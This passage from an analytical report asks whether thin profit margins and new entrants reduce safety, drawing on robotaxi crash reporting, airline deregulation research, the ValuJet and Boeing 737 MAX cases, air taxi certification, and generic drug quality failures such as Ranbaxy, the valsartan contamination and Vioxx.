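In the American cases, officials imposed the penalties that changed what firms did, and parent companies decided whether to keep funding them. Waymo had a record month for ridership in September 2026, after the school-bus recall, the flood recall and the crash with the child. Riders may have been right to keep using it, if its cars are as safe as the figures suggest. But there is almost no evidence of customers leaving a robotaxi firm over safety, and in many places they had no other driverless service to switch to.

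Officials could act because every firm needed their permission, and news coverage helped them. Reports about school buses, for example, prompted the federal investigation. The effects of reputation and law are therefore hard to separate. If reporters lose interest when robotaxis become ordinary, regulators will need another way to learn about lapses that injure nobody.

A slow decline in caution would also be hard to see in Waymo's published figures, because they pool all miles since the service began. About 100 million of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. If injury crashes had become 25% more frequent in those six months, the pooled rate would have risen by only about 9%. Figures for a single year would show the change better. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's usual rate implies about 140 injury crashes a year, and a rise to 175 would stand out clearly. Serious crashes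 are too rare for this, since the usual rate implies about two a year, and four or five might be bad luck.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its monthly mileage in each place, separately for driverless and supervised cars, and that NHTSA keep one clear record per crash. With that data, anyone could have compared Cruise with Waymo in 2023, and could compare Tesla and Zoox with Waymo now. Regulators would also need to publish counts of incidents without a crash, such as passing stopped school buses or driving into closed lanes, which are much more common than serious injuries and would show a decline in safety sooner. The effect of thin margins would remain unknown until robotaxi firms start to undercut each other on price, and measuring it will require the reporting rules to be in force before then.

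## Airlines and aviation startups: do thin margins and new entrants cost lives?

Unlike robotaxi firms so far, American airlines have fought many price wars. Until Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled their fares and decided who could fly which route. Fares then fell, dozens of new airlines started, and most of them failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft, pilots and airlines, kept its safety rules in force throughout.

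Few historical cases test commoditization better than airlines. A seat from Atlanta to Tampa is much the same on any airline, and fares and market entry changed a great deal while the minimum safety standard for large airlines stayed roughly the same.

Accidents did not become more frequent after deregulation. The established airlines' accident rate per departure fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, according to work by Oster and Zorn that Rose (1991) summarizes in *Fear of Flying?*. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, which skimped maintenance should make more common, fell by 71%. Rose also fitted a trend to the years before deregulation and found that later accident rates stayed close to it, though the rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it.

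But accidents might have fallen even faster if airlines had stayed few and comfortable. To find out, economists compared airlines with each other.

### Profitable airlines and struggling ones

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline that earned less in one year had more accidents in the next. In her model, the expected number of accidents for airline $i$ in year $t$ is

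$$E(n_{it}) = D_{it}\,e^{X_{it}\beta},$$

where $D$ is the number of departures and $X$ is a list of things that might affect the accident rate. The list includes the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue), the average length of the airline's flights, the total miles it had ever flown, its share of international flights and whether it flew in Alaska. A separate term for each year absorbs anything that affected all airlines at once, such as better radar.

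An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower expected accident rate, 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval that runs from a 14% reduction to no change.

Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, rather than with other airlines, to check whether profitable airlines were safer only because they were better managed. The link between profits and safety was stronger in this comparison, so a given airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years.

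The link between margins and safety also depended on the airline's size. The table shows what Rose's coefficients imply for a margin five percentage points higher. Incidents are dangerous events that cause no death, serious injury or major damage.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Medium | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
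| Large | 3% fewer | 4% more |

The differences between airline sizes could be due to chance for accidents but not for incidents. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so richer large airlines may just report more of them. If struggling small airlines report a smaller share of theirs, the true link for them is stronger than the table shows.

Rose offers several explanations for the difference. Large airlines can borrow in a bad year, the public knows more about them, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Rose had no reliable financial accounts for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes, so even the "small" airlines in the study were among the bigger ones in the country.

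A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, its likelihood of an accident was 7% lower. Madsen did not think managers consciously traded safety for a profit target, but a manager just short of one has the most to gain from a small saving. These findings suggest that an airline in deep financial trouble may take more care than one close to its profit goal.

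Maintenance is an obvious place for airlines to save money. *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) used engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney and found that airlines ran engines significantly longer between major overhauls after deregulation, but that the engines did not shut down in flight more often. An earlier version covered the complete histories of only 42 engines at seven airlines, and engine shutdowns are only one sign of poor maintenance. Still, the result suggests that some of the overhauls done under regulation did not make flying safer.

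### New airlines and old ones

In *Airline Safety*, Barnett and Higgins (1989) found that from 1979 to 1986, a passenger on a jet airline created by deregulation faced about twelve times the risk of death per flight that a passenger on one of the old trunk airlines did. According to Rose's summary, the risk was one in 870,000 flights on the new airlines and one in 11.8 million on all the established airlines. Domestic jet travel was three times safer than in 1971–78, and without the new airlines it would have been nearly five times safer. Together, these figures imply that the new airlines operated about 5% of flights but accounted for about 40% of the risk on an average flight.

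The gap is statistically significant, but it depends on very few crashes. Of the 19 new airlines, 16 had no passenger deaths, and the other three had one fatal accident each.

The answer also depends on which airlines count as new. World Airways, for instance, had a terrible record over a small number of scheduled flights. Studies of fatal accidents count it as an entrant, although it had been flying charters for decades.

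Most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, instead found no significant difference between new and old airlines. William Evans, who studied 105 airlines from 1971 to 1987, estimated that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents as established ones in similar conditions. He suggested that the FAA had watched the new ones more closely.

Both results could be right. Most accidents kill nobody, and new airlines may have been just as good at avoiding those. But pilot error led to 0.60 accidents per million departures at the new airlines, against 0.16 at the trunk airlines, and the new airlines' pilots may have had less experience. Rose found that an airline's own experience made no clear difference to its total accidents but made a large difference to its fatal accidents and incidents. An airline that had flown an extra 2.5 billion miles reported 63% fewer incidents, other things equal.

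### What a fatal crash costs an airline

Insurance pays for the lost aircraft and the victims' claims, so an airline's main remaining costs after a crash are higher premiums and lost passengers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, measured how passengers and investors responded to 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days. The loss was about \$12 million in 1990 dollars, which would be \$120,000 per death for a crash that killed 100 people.

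Before deregulation, passengers hardly reacted to crashes. The airlines involved in the 13 crashes after 1978 each seem to have lost between 10% and 15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months and mostly in the first two, though Borenstein and Zimmerman call the evidence weak. Losing an average of about 3% of its business for four months gives an airline a reason to avoid crashes, but that loss hardly matches the harm a crash causes.

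Still, if the estimate is right, passengers punished airlines more once they had more choice and lower fares, which is what we would expect if competition keeps sellers careful.

Investors reacted more strongly to crashes that were the pilots' fault. Mitchell and Maloney studied 34 of these and found that the airline's stock fell by an average of 2.3% over two days. Higher insurance premiums accounted for between a third and a half of the drop, so insurers may discipline airlines about as much as passengers do.

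Rose warns against reading too much into small reactions to a crash. People know that even careful airlines occasionally crash, so they may learn little about an airline from one crash. A small penalty could mean that passengers don't notice carelessness, or that the threat of a large penalty has already prevented it.

Passengers would struggle to pick a safe airline from its record. When researchers ranked the major US airlines by risk of death in each of three overlapping decades, a different airline was safest each time, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two decades.

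### ValuJet

ValuJet began flying from Atlanta on October 26, 1993, with two old DC-9 jets and eight flights a day. It sold cheap seats without meals or a frequent-flyer program. It had 22 planes by the end of 1994 and 52 by May 1996. A senior vice president who joined in June 1994 later told investigators that he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997).

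ValuJet kept its costs low partly by contracting out work that older airlines did themselves. It had contracts with 21 maintenance firms, three of which did its heavy overhauls. One of these was SabreTech in Miami, which hired much of its workforce from temporary agencies. Of the 587 people who worked on three ValuJet planes there in early 1996, three-quarters came from agencies, and only about a third of those had a mechanic's license.

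SabreTech's mechanics removed expired oxygen generators from these planes. These canisters make oxygen for passengers' masks through a chemical reaction and become very hot. Each needed a plastic safety cap to stop it from going off. SabreTech had no caps, but workers signed the paperwork as if they had fitted them. The company then boxed the generators and returned them to ValuJet with a shipping ticket that described them as empty.

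On May 11, 1996, ValuJet staff loaded the boxes of oxygen generators into the hold of Flight 592 from Miami to Atlanta. At least one generator went off and started a fire, and the plane crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after takeoff. All 110 people on board died.

The NTSB blamed SabreTech for the packing, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in that type of hold. The FAA had received a recommendation in 1988 to require them, as Lopez reported for FlightGlobal. ValuJet had inspected SabreTech in February 1996 and asked for written answers about the faults it found, but it had received none by the time of the crash.

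FAA staff carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet in two and a half years, but the inspector responsible for the airline's maintenance never completed one at SabreTech. The FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors but didn't get them, because the staffing formula didn't account for how fast an airline was growing. In February 1996 an internal FAA report recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to qualify for its license again, but neither the Atlanta office nor ValuJet saw the report until after the crash. The Atlanta office did stop ValuJet's expansion in February, but the NTSB concluded that by then the airline had already outgrown its ability to oversee its maintenance.

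Passengers had no reliable way to know any of this. After the crash, the transportation secretary and the head of the FAA insisted that ValuJet was safe, while their department's inspector general said on television that she had long been worried about it. The FAA grounded the airline on June 18. A member of Congress said at the hearing recorded in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996) that at least 13 of the 34 incidents the FAA cited had happened before the crash.

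ValuJet paid the FAA \$2 million, retrained its pilots and mechanics, cut the number of its contractors and resumed flights on September 30 with a much smaller fleet. In July 1997 it announced a merger with the smaller AirTran Airways, and that autumn it took AirTran's name. It did this openly and lawfully, although Klein and Leffler's model assumes that a firm that has lost its customers' trust cannot return under a new name. Southwest Airlines bought the company in 2011 and the AirTran name lasted until 2014. The airline never had another fatal crash. Because the FAA had first made it rebuild its maintenance program, passengers who had forgotten its past were probably no worse off.

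ValuJet's safety problems came from growing faster than it could supervise its contractors, and faster than the FAA could supervise it, rather than from thin margins. It was one of the most profitable airlines in the country, earning about \$68 million on revenue of about \$368 million in 1995.

### The long fall in the risk of flying

Arnold Barnett of MIT has since estimated the worldwide risk of death from flying. The oldest and the two most recent figures below come from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, and the others come from an AFP report that MIT News quotes.

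| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century, an improvement of roughly 7% a year. Europe deregulated its airlines too in that period, and low-cost airlines spread across most of the world. The largest improvement from one decade to the next came after 2007, when many of these airlines were growing fast.

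Deaths vary a lot from year to year. In 2025 eight fatal accidents killed 394 people (AVweb, *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*). Two of them, involving an Air India flight and an American regional jet, accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board, according to the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). Measured over five-year periods, the fatal accident rate has kept improving, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25 (newmobility.news, *IATA Safety Report 2025*, 2026).

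Better aircraft explain a good deal of this. Jets replaced propeller planes, engines became far more reliable, and cockpits gained systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain and aircraft. An airline gets most of these benefits just by buying a modern plane, however thin its margins.

Aircraft can't be the whole explanation, though, because airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. In 2025 African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.32 worldwide. Africa's airlines also fly older planes to worse airports, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of rules and supervision.

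IATA's figures show a similar gap between airlines that pass its safety audit, with 0.98 accidents per million flights, and those not on its register, with 2.55. Careful airlines are more likely to seek an audit, so not all of the difference is due to the audit.

Airlines also learn from each other's crashes. Independent investigators publish what went wrong, so a flaw exposed by one airline's crash becomes known to all its rivals. Price competition would otherwise give airlines more reason to keep such lessons to themselves, but publication leaves them little to gain by doing so.

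But published findings have little effect until somebody acts on them. The smoke detector recommendation went unused for eight years, and the FAA ordered airlines to install detectors and extinguishing systems only after Flight 592. IATA now complains that governments take too long to finish accident reports.

### Boeing, a famous firm with one rival

Boeing's record suggests that caution does not come mainly from a valuable name and healthy profits. Airbus was its only rival in the market for large airliners, and Boeing made an operating profit of about \$12 billion in 2018. Yet two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

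Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, after American Airlines had agreed to buy many of Airbus's more efficient new A320s. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual and wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest a discount of \$1 million per plane if that training proved necessary. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made the software force the nose down until the pilots lost control.

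The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

The first crash did not worry investors for long either. Boeing's share price reached a record on March 1, 2019, four months later. It fell about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, as one country after another grounded the plane. The US grounding lasted 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing around \$20 billion.

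In 1979, a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Rose reports that its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value within four days, and a further 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. A study of 18 routes found no sign that passengers avoided the DC-10 afterwards.

Airlines could not easily switch from Boeing because Airbus had sold its production for years ahead. The owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 MAX jets in June 2019, while the plane was still grounded. Having only one rival seems to have given Boeing a reason to hurry without giving its customers an easy alternative. That resembles the early-launch problem that Choi and colleagues describe more than the fading premium in Shapiro's model.

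Boeing's case shows that profits, fame and fear of scandal may not be enough to keep a company careful when the regulator relies on the company's own judgment, though a single case cannot establish that high margins make firms careless. Boeing's safety problems continued in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA then limited how many of the planes Boeing could build.

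By contrast, an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that regulators would overreact to the crashes, raising fares and pushing travelers onto the roads, where the risk of death is much higher.

### Air taxis before their first paying passenger

Joby and Archer, two Californian companies, are developing electric air taxis that take off vertically like a helicopter and fly on wings like a plane. They are early deployers in almost every respect, except that aviation law stops them from selling rides until they prove the aircraft is safe.

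An air taxi company needs several approvals from the FAA. A type certificate covers the design. Because these aircraft are neither ordinary planes nor helicopters, the FAA had to write special criteria for each design, which it did for both companies in 2024. The company must agree with the FAA on how to prove that it meets each criterion, then test parts, systems and whole aircraft, and finally carry out flight tests that count toward certification, with FAA pilots taking part. A production certificate shows that its factory can build every copy to the approved design. An air carrier certificate allows it to run an airline, and both companies have already earned one with conventional planes. Their pilots also need a qualification for this class of aircraft.

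Neither company has finished. In the summer of 2026, Joby still had "a finite amount of work" to do before the flight tests that count could begin, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* (2026). If it carries paying passengers by the end of the year, it will presumably be under some other permission, perhaps in Dubai, where it has exclusive rights to run air taxis.

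Archer announced in November that an FAA certificate would let it start piloted flights in Los Angeles within weeks (EconoTimes, *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval*, 2026). This "market survey" certificate allows demonstrations but not paying passengers. Archer also planned test flights between cities in California, Texas and Florida (Aviation Week, *Archer Plans Multistate ‘No Roads’ Midnight Flight Tour*, 2026). Its aircraft had not yet switched from hovering to flying on its wings with a pilot on board, which its chief executive expected it to do by the end of the year (24/7 Wall St., *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight*, 2026). Carrying paying passengers in 2027 depends on completing that transition.

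Archer forecast revenue of \$5 million to \$6 million for the last quarter of 2026 and an adjusted loss of \$185 million to \$205 million, more than thirty times as much. A company losing money at that rate has a strong reason to launch early, but the certification requirement prevents it. Waiting for a certificate can put a company out of business. Two German developers, Lilium and Volocopter, became insolvent in late 2024 before either had opened a regular service. But the wait also keeps early mistakes away from passengers. When a Joby prototype broke up and crashed in California in 2022, nobody was on board.

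Certification is weaker protection once a company starts to grow. ValuJet had a valid certificate too, but the FAA had certified it as an airline with two planes, of a design that had been flying since the 1960s. If air taxis become cheap and common, the FAA will have to judge whether each operator can maintain hundreds of aircraft.

### Margins, entrants and rules, taken separately

The evidence suggests that thinner margins modestly raise accident rates. In Rose's data, accident rates fell by about 7% a year apart from any effect of margins, and a 7.6-point drop in an airline's margin offset about one year of that decline. The effect was strongest at smaller airlines.

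Low fares also saved lives outside aviation because some people flew instead of driving. By one estimate, this reduced US road deaths by about 1,700 a year. Rose thought this figure implausibly high, but calculated that even a fifth of it would exceed passenger deaths on US airlines in any year of the 1980s.

Margins have not stayed thin, though. After a series of mergers, four airlines came to carry about four-fifths of US domestic passengers. US airlines' safest years, between a regional crash near Buffalo in 2009 and a collision over Washington in 2025, were mostly years of fewer competitors and higher profits. It's hard to say how much the mergers helped safety.

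Most entrants were as safe as established airlines, and the exceptions did most of the harm. The average safety record of entrants is therefore a poor measure of the danger of easy entry, which depends on the worst few firms and how quickly someone notices them. The ValuJet case suggests that regulators should look at how fast a firm is growing and how much of its work it contracts out, as well as how new it is.

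The effect of rules is harder to measure because every large US airline had to follow the same ones. Commuter airlines are the best comparison. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment, just as deregulation brought them many new routes. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the drop came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed. Commuter airlines were also replacing piston-engine planes with better turboprops, which contributed to the drop.

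ValuJet and Boeing both operated under detailed rules, but in both cases the FAA relied on a company to check work that the agency did not check. The airline record therefore supports a minimum safety standard backed by inspectors who keep up with the industry. It can't show how a price war would affect safety without such a standard, because no US airline has fought a price war without one.

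## Medicines: can reputation work when buyers cannot see quality?

After a plane crash, the public learns which airline was flying, and investigators publish the cause. A faulty medicine rarely gets that attention. If a blood-pressure pill contains too little of its active ingredient, the patient's blood pressure stays high, but that might happen for many other reasons, so she and her doctor have little reason to suspect the pill.

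Generic drugs, the copies that other companies sell once a patent ends, are also close to a pure commodity, so margins are thin. Buyers rarely detect defects in the drugs, and in Shapiro's model carelessness is most profitable when both conditions hold.

### How a patented drug becomes a commodity

A company that develops a new drug must test it in clinical trials, often on thousands of patients, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it on the US market. Patents then keep competitors out, typically for a little over a decade after launch, and the company can charge many times what a pill costs to make.

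Before the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a competitor who wanted to copy a modern drug after its patent expired usually had to repeat much of this testing, so many off-patent drugs had no generic version. The Act removed most of that burden. A generic maker now has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that it is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers about the same amount of the drug to the blood at about the same speed.

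To test this, the company usually gives both versions to a few dozen volunteers and measures the total amount of drug in their blood over time and its peak level. It then divides the generic's average for each measure by the original's. The 90% confidence interval for each ratio must lie between 80% and 125%, and the averages have to be much closer than that for the interval to fit.

State laws let pharmacists replace a brand-name drug with its generic, and insurers push them to do so. Generics made up about 19% of US prescriptions in 1984. They now make up over 90% of prescriptions but less than 13% of prescription drug spending, according to the FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026).

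Prices fall quickly as generic makers enter. FDA economists studied drugs that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017, and compared the average price generic makers received with the price of the original before they arrived:

| Number of generic makers | Generic price if the original cost \$100 |
|---|---|
| One | \$61 |
| Two | \$46 |
| Four | \$21 |
| Six or more | Less than \$5 |

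Low prices also drive manufacturers back out of the market. Research cited in the FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) found that the typical generic had two manufacturers and that 40% had only one. A product with only two sellers can still be a commodity, because the buyers are large enough to keep prices low. The four biggest purchasing groups, which negotiate on behalf of hospitals and clinics, handle about 90% of the US market for medical supplies. Some of their contracts let them drop a manufacturer as soon as a rival offers a lower price, so the manufacturer must match it, sometimes below its own costs, or lose the business.

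### Why the pharmacist can't tell either

George Ball (2025), a professor of operations management at Indiana University, told a US Senate committee that one company may make a generic with trained staff, modern equipment and good ingredients, while another makes a generic of the same design with poorly trained staff, badly calibrated equipment and doubtful suppliers. Both products carry the same FDA approval, and virtually nobody in the supply chain can tell them apart.

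A pharmacist would need a laboratory to measure what is in a tablet, and the FDA treats the identity of the factory that made it as confidential. The FDA also doesn't name the drugs that come from factories where its inspectors found problems (Nixdorf, Cenziper and colleagues, 2026, *We Know Where Our Food and Clothes Are Made*). Their news organization, ProPublica, sued the FDA for documents and built a search tool, *Where Was My Generic Prescription Drug Made?*, which matches the information on a prescription label to a factory.

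Patients have even less information about quality. A pharmacy may change suppliers between refills, so a patient who feels worse in March may be taking a different company's pill from the one she took in February. A wholesaler, pharmacy chain or purchasing group usually chooses the manufacturer, and it doesn't experience the drug's effects.

### Side effects, recalls and shortages

In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether a generic drug's safety depends on where it is made. They used a database of drug labels to identify where generics came from, and matched drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route into the body, so that any difference in safety would probably come from manufacturing. They counted the reports the FDA had received of serious adverse events, such as hospitalization, disability and death, for each drug.

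Generics from India had 54% more serious adverse events than equivalent drugs from the United States, ScienceAlert reported. The sample contained 1,284 generics from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, a summary for Australian rheumatologists.

The result matters for commoditization because the gap was concentrated in older generics. George Ball, one of Noh's co-authors, attributes this to the lower margins on older drugs, which give their makers more reason to cut costs. But age is only an indirect measure of margins, since some old drugs with a single maker are very profitable.

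Adverse event reports are also a rough measure of quality. Patients and doctors report only some of the harm they see, they can't be sure that a drug caused it, and a more widely used drug will produce more reports. Ball argues that such random errors would hide a difference between countries rather than create one. That is right if the errors are random, but manufacturers forward most of the reports the FDA receives, so a company that passes on every complaint may look more dangerous than one that loses them.

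Law may also explain part of the gap. The FDA traditionally inspected American factories with little or no warning but gave Indian ones weeks or months to prepare. When it tried unannounced inspections in India, the odds of a factory receiving the worst result were nearly 250% higher than in earlier, announced inspections of the same factories. If 10% had received that result in announced inspections, about 28% would have received it in unannounced ones. Some factories may have got worse between the two visits, but the jump suggests that many had been hiding problems, so thin margins seem to do more harm where inspectors give notice.

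In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) studied 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014. They used the FDA's list of approved drugs to measure how much competition each company faced. Companies that faced more competition had more recalls for manufacturing faults, including faults serious enough to kill. Shah suggested in Drug Discovery and Development that these companies may hire less experienced workers, service machines less often or buy cheaper ingredients.

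Recall counts can also mislead, because a company that looks hard for its own faults will recall more. Ball and colleagues suspect that competition makes the count too low. Managers have some discretion over less serious recalls, and those under pressure may avoid them, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where Wowak worked. If so, recall counts understate how much competition weakens quality.

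The FDA reached a similar conclusion by studying drug shortages. Its economists examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. The median drug was first approved almost 35 years earlier, and about two-thirds had generic versions. On average, their prices were at the 36th percentile for drugs of the same form, cheaper than most but not extremely cheap. The FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality* attributes about 62% of the shortages to manufacturing or quality problems.

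The FDA concluded that the market doesn't reward manufacturers for quality beyond the legal minimum, because buyers can't tell which factories are well run. Purchasers may reject a more reliable supplier that charges only slightly more, because hospitals, insurers and patients bear most of the cost of a shortage. A manufacturer that neglects its factory and then fails to deliver may lose some revenue and reputation, but only for a while.

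A shortage isn't quite the same as an unsafe drug. It can occur because a company or regulator found a fault and stopped production, in which case the safety rules worked. But the risk of a shortage also weakens the rules, because a regulator can't easily shut out a careless supplier that has only one competitor. To prevent shortages, the FDA has let banned factories keep exporting certain generics to the United States, and Nixdorf and colleagues found that it did so without informing the public.

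### Ranbaxy's invented data

Ranbaxy was once one of India's largest drugmakers (Counterview, 2025) and an early seller of cheap generics in the United States. In 2004 inspectors for the World Health Organization found fraud at a laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. The company's new head of research asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data behind its other products.

Thakur found that Ranbaxy had invented or manipulated test results for products it sold in dozens of countries. For example, staff had run tests within a few days and recorded them as showing how well a drug keeps over many months. His boss reported this to members of the board without result, and resigned. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

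The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factories in 2006 but took until September 2008, three years after Thakur's letter, to ban imports of more than thirty drugs from two of them. In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company paid \$500 million in criminal and civil penalties. American prosecutors charged no executives. Thakur received about \$48 million of the penalties as a whistleblower.

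The penalty looks smaller compared with Ranbaxy's sales in the meantime. In November 2011 the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of Lipitor, the best-selling cholesterol drug, made at a factory in New Jersey. The company reportedly sold about \$600 million worth in six months.

The brothers who controlled Ranbaxy had agreed to sell their stake to the Japanese drugmaker Daiichi Sankyo in June 2008, three months before the import ban. Daiichi Sankyo paid about \$4.6 billion for its majority stake and soon wrote off most of it, partly because of the financial crisis. In 2014 the Indian company Sun Pharma agreed to buy all of Ranbaxy for \$3.2 billion, and later absorbed it. Buyers and investors eventually punished Ranbaxy, but by then it had new owners. In 2016 a tribunal in Singapore ordered the brothers to pay Daiichi Sankyo roughly \$500 million for concealing how serious the American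 investigation was.

### A carcinogen in valsartan

Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient for many generic versions of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug. Around 2012 it switched to a higher-yield process that also produced NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people. Neither the company nor its regulators were testing for it.

In 2018 a customer, reportedly the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, asked Huahai about an unexplained signal in a laboratory test. Huahai informed regulators, and European and American recalls began in July. By then patients had been taking contaminated tablets for about six years. An FDA inspector had noticed in May 2017 that Huahai was dismissing unexplained signals in its tests, but the FDA took no strong action until September 2018, after the recall, when it banned imports from the factory.

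Some tablets contained about 200 times the acceptable daily amount of NDMA, but the risk to each patient was small. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from affected batches every day for four years, one more of them would get cancer at some point in their lives. About 3,100 of those 8,000 would get cancer anyway, so no patient or doctor could have detected the extra case.

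Huahai's annual profit fell by more than 80% in 2018, then recovered most of the loss the following year. The FDA lifted its ban in 2021, while patients and insurers pursued lawsuits in American courts. The recall also hurt the companies that had sold tablets containing Huahai's ingredient under their own names. Several other manufacturers then found similar impurities in their own blood-pressure drugs.

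Ranbaxy lied, whereas Huahai mainly failed to investigate. Thin margins probably encouraged Huahai to switch to a cheaper process, but a company with high margins might have switched too, since nobody expected the process to produce NDMA.

### Most generics are fine, and brands hide risks too

These failures are not typical. In 2008 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 47 studies comparing brand-name heart drugs with their generics, 38 of them randomized trials, and found no evidence that the brands worked better. Most of the trials were small and short, so they could easily have missed rare harms. FDA scientists also reviewed 2,070 bioequivalence studies from 1996 to 2007 and found that the total amount of drug absorbed differed between generics and the originals by about 3.5% on average. Companies submitted those studies themselves, as Ranbaxy did, but most of them probably did not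 cheat.

Tests of drugs already on sale are more reassuring. In 2020 FDA chemists reported that all 252 samples of difficult-to-make drugs from 46 manufacturers met the legal standard. But a test of that size would probably miss a fault that affected one batch in a thousand.

The average generic can be as good as the original while a few makers cause most of the harm, much like the airlines that started after deregulation. The minimum standard seems to keep most of the market safe even when generics sell for a twentieth of the original price, so thin margins alone don't ruin quality.

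High margins do not protect it either, as Vioxx showed. The American company Merck began selling this patented painkiller in 1999, and by 2003 sales had reached about \$2.5 billion a year. In 2000 Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, although its research chief had privately written that the heart risk was real. The published article also left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients.

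The FDA added a warning to Vioxx's label in 2002, but Merck went on advertising the drug. The company withdrew it on September 30, 2004, after another Merck trial found that patients taking Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

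Merck's shares fell 27% in one day. Merck later paid \$4.85 billion to settle lawsuits and \$950 million to settle a government investigation of its marketing, a total of a little more than two years of Vioxx sales. Sales of Celebrex, a similar drug from Pfizer, fell by almost half in 2005. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* describes this kind of damage to collective reputation.

Merck had a huge premium and a famous name to lose. Once evidence of the danger appeared, admitting it would have meant losing both immediately, while staying silent might have preserved them. A large premium can therefore give a company a reason to prevent harm before a launch and to hide it afterwards.

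### The FDA's attempts to make quality visible

In 2019 the FDA proposed rating each factory on its quality management maturity, meaning how far it goes beyond the legal minimum to prevent problems. Companies could publish their ratings, and purchasers could demand them in contracts and pay more for drugs from better factories.

Seven years later, buyers still have no ratings. An advisory committee unanimously supported the idea in 2022, but the program remains a voluntary trial. The FDA assessed nine sites in 2024, started on a second group in 2025, and invited up to nine more to apply by April 2026, according to its Federal Register notice (2026). Three assessors spend up to five days with each site, which then receives its own scores. The goals listed on the FDA's *CDER Quality Management Maturity* page include recognizing good factories, but not informing purchasers. A factory with the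 worst inspection result can't take part.

Quality management varied widely even among factories with acceptable inspection records. *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) reports scores out of 5 in five areas for the nine sites assessed in 2024. The best site averaged 4.6 and the worst 2.4. Twum, an FDA specialist, identified the sites only by letter, so hospitals cannot tell how their suppliers scored.

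George Ball and colleagues tested whether thousands of consumers and pharmacists would use quality ratings to choose between drugs. Participants preferred American drugs when they saw only the country of origin. When they also saw star ratings, they preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. They made these choices on a screen, and real patients rarely choose the manufacturer, so ratings would probably need to persuade large purchasers.

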